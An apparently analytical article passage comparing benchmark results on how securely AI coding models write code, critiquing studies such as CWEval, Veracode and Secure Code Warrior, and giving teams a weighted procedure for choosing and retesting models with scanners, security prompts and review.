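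The table doesn't show which vendor improves fastest, because OpenAI's releases span more than two years and MiniMax's less than six months. Some of the smaller changes are also uncertain, since only OpenAI's and DeepSeek's improvements and Z.ai's at k = 50 would clearly remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 50 tests in the paper. MiniMax's result at k = 50 is right at the cutoff.

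Google improved more than its row suggests. Its share of working answers rose from 69% to 94%, and its share of answers that were both working and secure rose about as much, from roughly 38% to 66%. The gap between the two shares therefore hardly changed, but the share of working code that was insecure fell from about 44% to 30%.

Some of the improvement may come from memorization, since CWEval's tasks were public before most of these models came out. Santos de Moura and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that memorization can't explain why the newest models still fail on some weaknesses, or why they fail on others that earlier models handled.

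*Smarter, but Not Safer*, an earlier study on the same tasks by Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with ten answers per task. At k = 10, the final gaps were 10 points for GPT-5.2, 17.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 25.2 for Llama 4 Scout. The paper calls the two proprietary families' progress of about five points "marginal".

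That figure matches only the first upgrade in each family. In the paper's statistical results, the gap narrowed by 4.7 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4o, but by 21.6 points from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.2. For Claude Sonnet, it narrowed by 4.4 points with the first upgrade and by 12.9 over the whole series. The paper's title therefore fits only Llama, whose gap did not change significantly. Even for Llama, the last step compares models with 70 billion parameters to one that the paper lists at 17 billion.

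Cannavale and colleagues also concluded that proprietary models were improving while open-weight ones were not. But Llama was the only open-weight family they tested, and in the later study all five open-weight families narrowed the gap for at least one value of k. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 28 points are also close to Llama 4 Scout's 29.6 at k = 1. Whether a model's weights are open is therefore a poor guide to how secure its code is.

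### What is behind Veracode's 62%?

Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 tasks, five for each combination of language and weakness. The languages are Java, JavaScript, C# and Python. The weaknesses are SQL injection, weak cryptography, log injection and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. In each task, the model completes a function from a comment that doesn't mention security, and Veracode's own static analyser checks the result. Veracode also reports how often the code is syntactically valid, but valid syntax doesn't show that the function works.

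The average was 55% in spring, 56% in July and 62% in October. In Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a software blogger checked the October figures and found that most of the rise had no visible source. These are the pass rates for each weakness:

| Weakness | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 83% | 83.7% |
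| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 12.6% |

The average of these four rates rose by only about one point, from 49.3% to 50.4%. The October headline instead matches the average score of the 18 models on the leaderboard, which Vonk calculates as 62.1%. The four language scores average 52.9%.

In a test with the same number of tasks in every combination, these three averages should be equal, but they differ by more than rounding can explain. Even if the models had passed every task on SQL injection and cryptography, the reported rates for the other two weaknesses would have pulled the average down to 57.7%. Either the breakdowns cover different models from the leaderboard, or Veracode weights the tasks unequally. The spring results had a similar mismatch, with the rates for the four weaknesses averaging 49% against a headline rate of 55%.

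The two headline figures may not be comparable either. Veracode's July press release, *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), describes 56% as the average across four rounds of testing and more than 100 models. If October's 62% covers only the latest 18 models, the comparison is between the newest models and a mixture of new and old ones. Even if each figure covers only one round, Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October, so adding stronger models could have raised the average without any vendor improving an existing one.

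Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol shared first place in October with 73%, one point above the best score a year earlier. That difference is less than one task out of 80. Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) gave GPT-5 mini 72% and GPT-5 70%. Veracode calls 73% a record but gives the previous high as 68%, which GPT-5.5 set in July, although both 2025 scores were higher.

Anthropic's score of 73% is better evidence of progress. In October 2025, new models from vendors other than OpenAI generally scored between 50% and 59%, and in spring 2026 Veracode still found no improvement in Claude. The new score is 14 points, or about 11 tasks, above the top of that range.

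### Which weaknesses remain?

Log injection is the clearest failure in this research. Every model that Cannavale and colleagues tested left the flaw in all of its working answers. Santos de Moura and colleagues found log-injection rates near 100% in every model family, for both flagship and compact models. In October, models passed only 12.6% of Veracode's log-injection tasks. The first two studies attacked the running code and Veracode used a static analyser, so a fault in one detection method is unlikely to explain the result.

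Veracode's explanation is that models recognise local patterns but can't follow data through an application. Vonk adds that a ready-made safe function usually exists for cross-site scripting but not for log injection. Both points may matter in large programs, but CWEval's task has almost no data flow to follow, because the message arrives as a parameter and goes into the log a line or two later, as in the `record` function. Models probably leave the newline in because they don't treat it as dangerous, or because ordinary logging code rarely removes it.

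HTTP response splitting (CWE-113) is the same mistake in another place. A web server sends the browser instructions, called headers, one per line, so an attacker who can insert a line break into a header value can add headers. Models carefully checked the value's type but didn't remove line breaks before using it. GPT-5 was the only flagship model to make more than half of its working answers secure, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain. Adding one step fixes the code, so the failure isn't due to a limit in the models' ability.

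Other weaknesses depend heavily on the vendor. On CWEval's cross-site scripting tasks, OpenAI's flagship went from often writing insecure code to never doing so, and Google, DeepSeek and MiniMax improved a lot. Both of Qwen's newest models still left the flaw in all of their working code, and Moonshot got worse. Path traversal lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. Among the newest models, only GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro had this flaw in less than half of their working answers. An average such as Veracode's 18% for cross-site scripting does not show differences this large.

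Some newer models also brought back weaknesses that their predecessors had avoided:

- OpenAI's newest models wrote more code that reads past the end of a buffer than GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which never did.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflow among the newest models, after Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost eliminated it.
- The newest DeepSeek models loaded untrusted data unsafely in almost every working answer.

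Cannavale and colleagues also found the buffer problem. It appeared in none of GPT-4 Turbo's working code and in all of GPT-5.2's, and Claude Sonnet showed the same change between versions. The researchers attribute this to the more elaborate pointer code that advanced models write. However, CWEval tests several weaknesses with only one or two tasks, so a jump from 0% to 100% may reflect a single coding pattern in one task. The result shows that an upgrade can make a model worse at something, but not how often the flaw would appear in other C programs.

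### Languages and libraries

C was the most vulnerable of the five main languages for 27 of the 32 models. For cross-site scripting, Gemini 3.7 Flash wrote almost no insecure code in Go or Python, but all of its working C code was insecure. Python and Go have a function that makes text safe to put in a web page, whereas in C the model has to write one.

The choice of library can affect security more than the choice of language. One group of CWEval tasks asks for code that checks a signed token, and the code should accept only the signing algorithm that the application uses. This restriction was missing from 73% of working answers in Go, 71% in C and 4% in Python. Python's library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it reads a token, so the models named one. On tasks that load YAML data, 80% of working Python answers loaded it unsafely, mostly because the models used an unsafe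 loader that the prompt had imported. None of the working JavaScript answers had this flaw, as JavaScript's standard loader is safe. In both cases the models wrote the simplest code that worked, and whether it was safe depended on the library's design or the prompt.

In Veracode's October results, models scored 31% in Java and 57–64% in the other three languages. Veracode suspects this is because models learned from large amounts of Java code written before modern security frameworks. That is plausible but untested, and differences between the languages' libraries could have the same effect.

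Frameworks also affect results for coding agents. *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make* (Ong and Vikati, April 2026) compared Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4. Both agents built the same web application in two repositories, and the study ran 33 attack tests on the finished code. The scores depended mostly on the framework. The experiment had only 12 sessions, so it could have missed a moderate difference between the agents.

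### Repository features and whole applications

The Checkmarx-funded study used larger tasks. Ilya Kabanov of the research organisation The Weather Report tested two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 200 tasks from CyberSecEval and SusVibes. *AI coding models make working code, not secure code* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the models solved 83–95% of the tasks, compared with 44–61% for an earlier generation, but that only 24–36% of their answers both worked and were free of the targeted flaw.

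*The Weather Report*, Checkmarx's page on the study, instead describes the second range as the share of working code that was secure. By that definition, between 20% and 34% of all answers both worked and were secure. Lagonsin also reports that two-thirds to three-quarters of the working answers had the flaw, which fits Checkmarx's version slightly better. Most working answers were insecure under either definition.

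The CyberSecEval prompts that refer to insecure practices, described earlier, may partly explain the low score. SusVibes doesn't have this problem, although its tasks are hard by design.

Kabanov also tried several ways to help the models:

| Help | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompt to follow security best practice | 1–8 points better on repository tasks |
| Instruction to reason harder | No more secure, and half as many working solutions |
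| Threat model before coding | 43–49% working and secure |
| Threat model, then a security review | 47–56% working and secure |

A threat model is a list of the ways someone might attack the program. In several cases the model included the right defence in this list and then wrote code without it, as some of Deng and colleagues' agents had done. Using both a threat model and a review cost four to five times as much as generating the code alone and raised the success rate by a factor of about 1.7, so each secure program would have cost two to three times as much.

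Secure Code Warrior had models build an entire expense management application with logins, file uploads, payments and a database. The first version of the study, done with RMIT University, covered six models. Each built the application ten times in each of 11 frameworks, which produced 660 codebases. Secure Code Warrior's *AI Trust Index* extends this to 16 models and 1,760 codebases. Three static analysers, Semgrep, Bearer and Bandit, scan the code, and an AI agent then tries to remove the false alarms.

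Almost a third of the more than 27,000 remaining findings concerned code that writes passwords, tokens or other sensitive data to a log file. Like log injection, which is a separate flaw, this weakness involves code that developers seldom think of as a security risk. Secure Code Warrior's *New research to help you take control of AI-driven development* puts the share of secure output at about 32% for the worst model and 65% for the best.

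All 1,760 codebases are versions of one application, so the study is narrower than it looks. If a model handles file uploads badly, the mistake can recur in 110 codebases. The index counts vulnerabilities rather than working features, so an application without a payment page could score better than a complete one. It also omits any flaw that all three scanners miss.

### Size, price and reasoning

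Of 22 comparisons between compact and flagship models on CWEval, 13 showed no significant difference in security, eight favoured the flagship and one favoured the compact model. That compact model was Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose gap at k = 1 was about five points narrower than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote almost as much working code as V4 Pro, but its gap was six points wider, so judging models only by whether their code works can miss differences in security.

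Upgrading to a newer model can reduce security. Based on the paper's figures, OpenAI's compact model GPT-5 mini had a gap of about 12 points, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Luna, had a gap of about 19.

Veracode's *2026 GenAI Report Infographic* (2026) gives July averages of 53% for large models and 51% for medium and small ones. In October, large models averaged 55% and small ones 51%. Models trained specially for code did no better than general-purpose ones, averaging 51% and 52% respectively. On CWEval, Qwen 3 Coder was clearly the least secure of the three Qwen flagships on six of the 16 weaknesses where models did worst.

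Secure Code Warrior concludes that price doesn't predict security. It cites Claude Fable 5, which cost $174.94 per run and came second of 16, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cost $0.58 and scored below average. But Gemini came 14th, so these two examples would equally support the conclusion that price does predict security. Comparing the price and rank of all 16 models would make a better argument.

The evidence on reasoning is mixed. Reasoning models averaged 56% in Veracode's July test and other models 51%, but Kabanov found no security benefit from asking for more reasoning. Cannavale and colleagues ran GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, and its gap at k = 1 was 14.4 points. GPT-5.6 Sol, which reasoned before answering, had a gap of 13 points on the same tasks. Vendors may therefore have improved security in ways that don't depend on reasoning, but one comparison between different models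 isn't enough to establish this.

### Why are the percentages so far apart?

| Comparison | What the model writes | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santos de Moura and colleagues | One function | Works and resists one attack | 13–28% of answers by the newest flagships work but are insecure |
| Veracode | One function | The analyser finds no flaw | 62% on average |
| Checkmarx-funded study | Code snippets and repository features | Works and lacks the targeted flaw | 24–36% |
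| Secure Code Warrior | A whole application | Fewer confirmed flaws than other models | 15 flaws per application |

The scores in Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) depend largely on which weaknesses it tests. Half of its tasks test for log injection and cross-site scripting, which most models fail to prevent, and the other half test for weaknesses that most models avoid. A model that passes only the easier half scores 50%, which is probably why six of the 11 models scored between 50% and 53%. If Veracode replaced log injection with another weakness that models usually avoid, the average score would jump without any change in the models.

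Benchmark scores also depend on how much code each task requires. If a model writes a security-sensitive function safely nine times in ten and its mistakes are independent, a feature that needs ten such functions will have all ten safe only about 35% of the time. The same model could therefore score well on CWEval and poorly on SusVibes.

Veracode also doesn't require the code to work, so its 62% would probably differ from the Checkmarx-funded study's 24–36% even if both had used the same tasks.

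### Do the rankings agree?

The top models seem to differ from one comparison to another, judging by the few models that appear in several of them. For a buyer, this is a bigger problem than differences in the percentages.

| Model | Secure Code Warrior (16 models) | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4th | Behind GPT-5.5 in both of Endor Labs' comparisons |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6th | Widest gap among the newest flagships on CWEval |
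| GPT-5.5 | 7th | 1st of 11 in Veracode's July test and 1st of 21 pairs at Endor Labs |
| GPT-5 mini | 16th | 1st in Veracode's October 2025 test |

GPT-5.5 has the most consistent evidence for a high ranking. It led two tests with different tasks and oracles, and Compagna reports that it kept first place in the Endor Labs standings after the company corrected its scoring. Yet six models, including the older GPT-5.1, beat it in Secure Code Warrior's index. Newer models don't always score higher in that index. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 45.5, well below the 65.2 of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5.

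GPT-5 mini ranked first in one comparison and last in another. It did well on single functions, in Veracode's test and on CWEval, but badly when it had to build an application. A small model may write a single query safely but leave out protections when it has to plan a whole program. The difference could also come from the scanners, because Veracode's analyser and the three open-source ones have different rules. Testing the model's applications with attacks would help to distinguish these explanations.

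Vendors' recommendations conflict as well. Armis Labs' *Trusted Vibing Benchmark* recommends Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 for sensitive code. In March, Endor Labs found that Gemini 3.1 Pro running in Cursor completed 13.4% of SusVibes tasks securely. Opus 4.6, also in Cursor, completed 7.8%, or 11.2% in later standings. GPT-5.4 in Codex did better than both, at 17.3%.

Secure Code Warrior's scores are also relative to the other models in its index, so they change when the company adds a model. GPT-5 mini scored 10.0 among the original six models and 21.6 among the 16, for the same code. The order of the original six stayed the same. A buyer can use the scores to compare two models within one edition but not to track a model over time.

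The newest models in these comparisons are Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, which Veracode tested in October, and their vendors have since released others. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the most encouraging recent result on CWEval. In Al Mamun and Uddin's experiment, 89.4% of its programs worked and were secure before any repair, compared with roughly 66% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues. But part of Sonnet's lead could come from writing a security test before each program.

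## How can a team turn the scores into a choice?

Two models with similar overall scores can suit different teams. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as coding agents on 450 tasks built from 150 real vulnerabilities, with prompts that didn't mention security. Claude Fable 5 wrote working and secure code for 25.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol for 24.7%. But Claude scored 34% on the Java tasks and GPT 16%, while GPT scored 38% on the Python tasks and Claude 24%. The Python lead could easily be chance, since those tasks cover only 22 vulnerabilities. The Java lead is more likely to be real, and a Java company that looked only at the totals would miss it.

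### A procedure

1. List the languages the team writes and the weaknesses that could hurt it, and estimate how much of its work is exposed to each.
2. Set minimum requirements for data handling, hosting, licence and cost, and discard the models that fail any of them.
3. Write down the weights for each weakness and the rule for calling a tie.
4. Test the remaining models for function and security together, on the team's own tasks and with the tools its developers will use.
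5. Keep every model that the test can't separate from the best one.
6. Choose the cheapest of those.

The minimum requirements come early because a good security score can't make up for failing them. If a contract forbids sending customer data abroad, a model that runs only on foreign servers can't be used. The team should check whether the vendor stores prompts or trains on them, since an agent may send whole files, including any passwords in them. An open-weight model run on the team's own hardware avoids that problem, but its licence may restrict commercial use. The cost limit should apply to the expected monthly bill, because a model with a low price per token may use many more tokens.

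The team could estimate its exposure from its last 200 changes that handled untrusted data. If 180 of them built database queries or system commands, its exposure to injection is about 90%. Counting past vulnerabilities would be less reliable, because a team that has always been careful about injection will have few on record even if most of its code is exposed.

### Weighting the weaknesses

Suppose the test gives these conditional vulnerability rates, the shares of working programs that are insecure (the numbers are invented):

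| Weakness | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Memory errors | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Each model's weighted rate is the sum of exposure × vulnerability rate over the weaknesses. For a team whose exposure is 90% injection and 10% memory errors:

- Model A: 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.13
- Model B: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.24

For a team whose exposure is 20% injection and 80% memory errors:

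- Model A: 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.34
- Model B: 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.17

The order of the two models reverses. Model A is better for teams whose exposure to injection is above 62.5%, and model B is better for teams below that.

These rates leave out programs that don't work, so the team should also require a minimum share of working code. It also has to check for ties. If each rate comes from 40 working programs, one per task, and we treat the two models' results as unrelated, the 95% interval for A's advantage for the first team runs from −4 to 26 points. That interval includes zero, so the first team should treat the models as tied and choose on cost unless a paired comparison or more tasks can separate them. For the second team, the interval for B's advantage runs from about 2 to 32 points, so B wins.

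A team can account for severity by multiplying exposure × severity × vulnerability rate for each type of flaw and adding the results. If the first team decides that a memory error would do ten times as much damage as an injection flaw, model A scores 0.9 × 1 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.40 = 0.49, and model B scores 0.375. B now looks better, although memory errors are only a tenth of the team's exposure. The score now measures expected damage instead of a rate, and lower is still better.

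The team should fix the severity weights before it sees any results. In this example, the order changes when the weight for a memory error passes 5.4, so someone who preferred model A could plausibly argue for a weight of 5, and someone who preferred B for 6. Weights based on the cost of past incidents are harder to adjust afterwards. If the team can't agree on one number, it can agree on a range in advance and treat the models as tied if the order changes within it.

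A weighted average can also hide a flaw the team could never accept. For such flaws, a fixed limit works better than a large weight. For example, a payment company might reject any model that leaves out permission checks in more than 5% of working programs, whatever its average score.

### The model alone or with its safeguards?

Developers rarely use a model on its own, and safeguards can help one model much more than another. Wu and colleagues retested four of the models in their study with one added sentence asking for code that was secure as well as functional. GPT-5.6 Sol's share of working and secure code rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose only from 18.0% to 19.1%. GPT's lead over DeepSeek grew from about 7 percentage points to 27. A team that plans to use such an instruction should include it in the test.

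**Security instructions.** The other two models, Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3, gained 16 to 17 points from the same sentence, and the share of working code changed little for any of the four. These gains are much larger than those in the earlier experiments on single functions, so a team can't assume the sentence will always help by the same amount. It did little to prevent flaws that depend on an unstated policy, such as which data a reply may reveal.

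Longer instructions can have side effects. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) examined 400 web applications built by two coding agents. A paragraph of requirements based on guidance from OWASP, a non-profit that works on web security, cut the reported security findings by about a third. It also roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications declared, and those packages brought more serious security warnings. Nobody confirmed that the findings were real vulnerabilities, but the result is a good reason to check packages as well as the agent's own code.

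The replay experiment by Deng and colleagues suggests that security-hardening instructions help with some causes of insecurity but not others. The instructions reduced the cases where a protection didn't reach all the code that needed it from 4 of 30 runs to 1. But unfinished temporary code caused the vulnerability in 6 of 21 runs both with and without the instructions. These samples are small, but a team could easily add a separate search for unfinished code before each release.

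**Secure code and libraries in context.** Models often copy what they are shown, so Santos de Moura and colleagues advise developers to put safe loaders and input-checking functions in the model's context. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how much the surrounding code matters in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. They removed a security-critical section from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to rewrite it. The agents did the same task in two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere was mostly secure and one where it was mostly insecure.

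Across five agents, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. The experiment had only 20 pairs of tasks, and a solution passed if the project built and one known attack failed, so a passing solution may not have done what the task required. Still, the difference between the two versions of the tasks is far larger than most differences between leading models.

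The effect was smaller when the same researchers had agents build web backends next to unrelated applications. Secure applications raised the share of working and secure code by 4.4 points on average, and insecure ones lowered it by 3.4. Telling agents to follow the existing style increased both effects. Compared with that instruction, a warning not to copy bugs reduced the harm from insecure applications but also the benefit from secure ones.

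A team with old, insecure code may gain more from repairing the parts that agents imitate than from switching models. It should also test candidate models inside its real projects, because a clean test project could make every model look safer than it is.

**Analyser feedback.** Lunghi and colleagues' Steering method runs Semgrep after each line the model writes. If Semgrep raises an alert, the method deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue. On RiskyPy, this raised DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's share of working and secure programs from 52.5% to 64.4% and used 1.7 times as many output tokens. Having the model criticise and revise its own code without an analyser did almost as well, at 63.5%, but used 18.3 times as many, so the analyser's main benefit was reducing token use.

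Steering didn't help the two Qwen2.5 models, which often couldn't make the repair. When the alert concerned `eval`, DeepSeek fixed 21 of 33 cases and broke none, while Qwen2.5-72B fixed 2 of 63 and broke 23. Replacing an unsafe XML parser with a safe one, a small local change, worked better. Lunghi and colleagues recommend passing on only alerts with a simple, clear fix and filtering out those that conflict with the task.

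How the analyser is connected to the model also affects the results. *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests a small model that fills in a program over several passes instead of writing it from start to finish. Feedback from standard Bandit or Semgrep raised the share of its programs that both worked and were secure from 14.7% to 17.3%. An analyser that reused existing rules from Bandit, Semgrep and CodeQL but could read unfinished programs raised it to 24.7%.

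**Weakness descriptions and tests.** The self-testing system of Al Mamun and Uddin also looks up five CWE entries that seem relevant to the task and gives them to the model before it writes code. On CWEval, this raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 81.2% with a plain prompt to 89.4%. The test-guided repairs that followed added less. But the entries must fit the task. On one JavaScript task, the number of working programs fell from 15 to 4 out of 20 when the model was given irrelevant advice about file paths.

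The evidence on human review is less direct. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) studied changes to 1,000 leading GitHub projects and found that flaws introduced by AI lasted longer and spread further when people reviewed the code superficially. Projects that review carelessly may differ in other ways, so this doesn't show how many flaws a careful review would catch. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) summarises a user study by Perry and colleagues, in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. The reviewer should therefore be someone other than the developer who worked with the model. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise manual review of all code that writes logs or HTTP headers, because almost every model gets this code wrong.

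A model can do a preliminary review. Sun and colleagues asked agents to check insecure code they had just written, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. The test included no secure code, so it didn't measure how often agents raise false alarms. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, asking for self-review hardly helped. A second model might notice more. Wu and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved about 112 of 450 tasks securely, but only 62 of these were the same. Together they solved 162, or 36%. A team would reach that rate only if it chose the secure answer every time there was one, and nobody has tested how close a reviewing model would come.

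### Does a cheaper model with a scanner beat the best model without one?

Published tests offer close but indirect evidence on this question because they compare weaker and stronger models rather than cheaper and more expensive ones. The percentages are the shares of tasks or programs in which the code both worked and was secure.

| Tasks | Weaker model with help | Stronger model without |
|---|---|---|
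| RiskyPy | Qwen2.5-72B with a scanner: 35.2% | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash: 52.5% |
| SecEvalPlus | Qwen2.5-72B with a scanner: 14.0% | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash: 31.4% |
| BaxBench (Python) | Qwen2.5-72B with a scanner: 13.5% | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash: 38.9% |
| CWEval | GPT-OSS-20B with CWE entries and tests: 79.7% | Claude Sonnet 5.5: 81.2% |
| Last Secure Code Benchmark | GLM-5.3 with a security reminder: 38.2% | Claude Fable 5: 25.1% |

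The claim fails for scanners in all three tests, even though the table shows Qwen's best result with any scanner method. The two models started far apart, so a scanner might still close a smaller gap between two current models.

Other kinds of help worked much better. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, scored 53.6% on its own but practically tied with an unaided Claude Sonnet 5.5 when given the CWE entries and tests. GLM-5.3 overtook Claude Fable 5 with a single extra sentence. With the same help as GPT-OSS, though, Sonnet scored 92.1%, about 12 points ahead. A fair comparison gives both models the safeguards that the team can afford.

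The cost should include people's time. Suppose one model costs $0.05 per task and another $0.50, and a reviewer costs $60 an hour. The more expensive model makes up the difference if it saves the reviewer 27 seconds per task. For a team that reviews everything, the price of the model may hardly matter.

### When to repeat the test

The team should repeat the test before it adopts a new version of the model, since an upgrade can bring back old weaknesses. It should do the same after changes to the agent harness, the standing instructions or the scanner's rules, and when it starts using a new programming language. For a hosted model, running a small fixed set of tasks every month can reveal changes the vendor didn't announce.

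A repeat test can be smaller than the first if it concentrates on the weaknesses with the largest weights. Suppose the current model always handles one of these weaknesses safely, and the new version gets it wrong one time in five. With ten independent tasks on that weakness, the team would miss the change about 11% of the time, and with 20 tasks, about 1% of the time. If the new version is better overall but worse on a critical weakness, the team can stay with the old version while it is available, or add a check for that weakness before switching.

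The tasks also need updating. The agents' contributions change the code that later agents will imitate, so results from a year-old copy of the project may no longer apply. The team should keep some of the new tasks out of its everyday tests so that developers don't tune their prompts to them.
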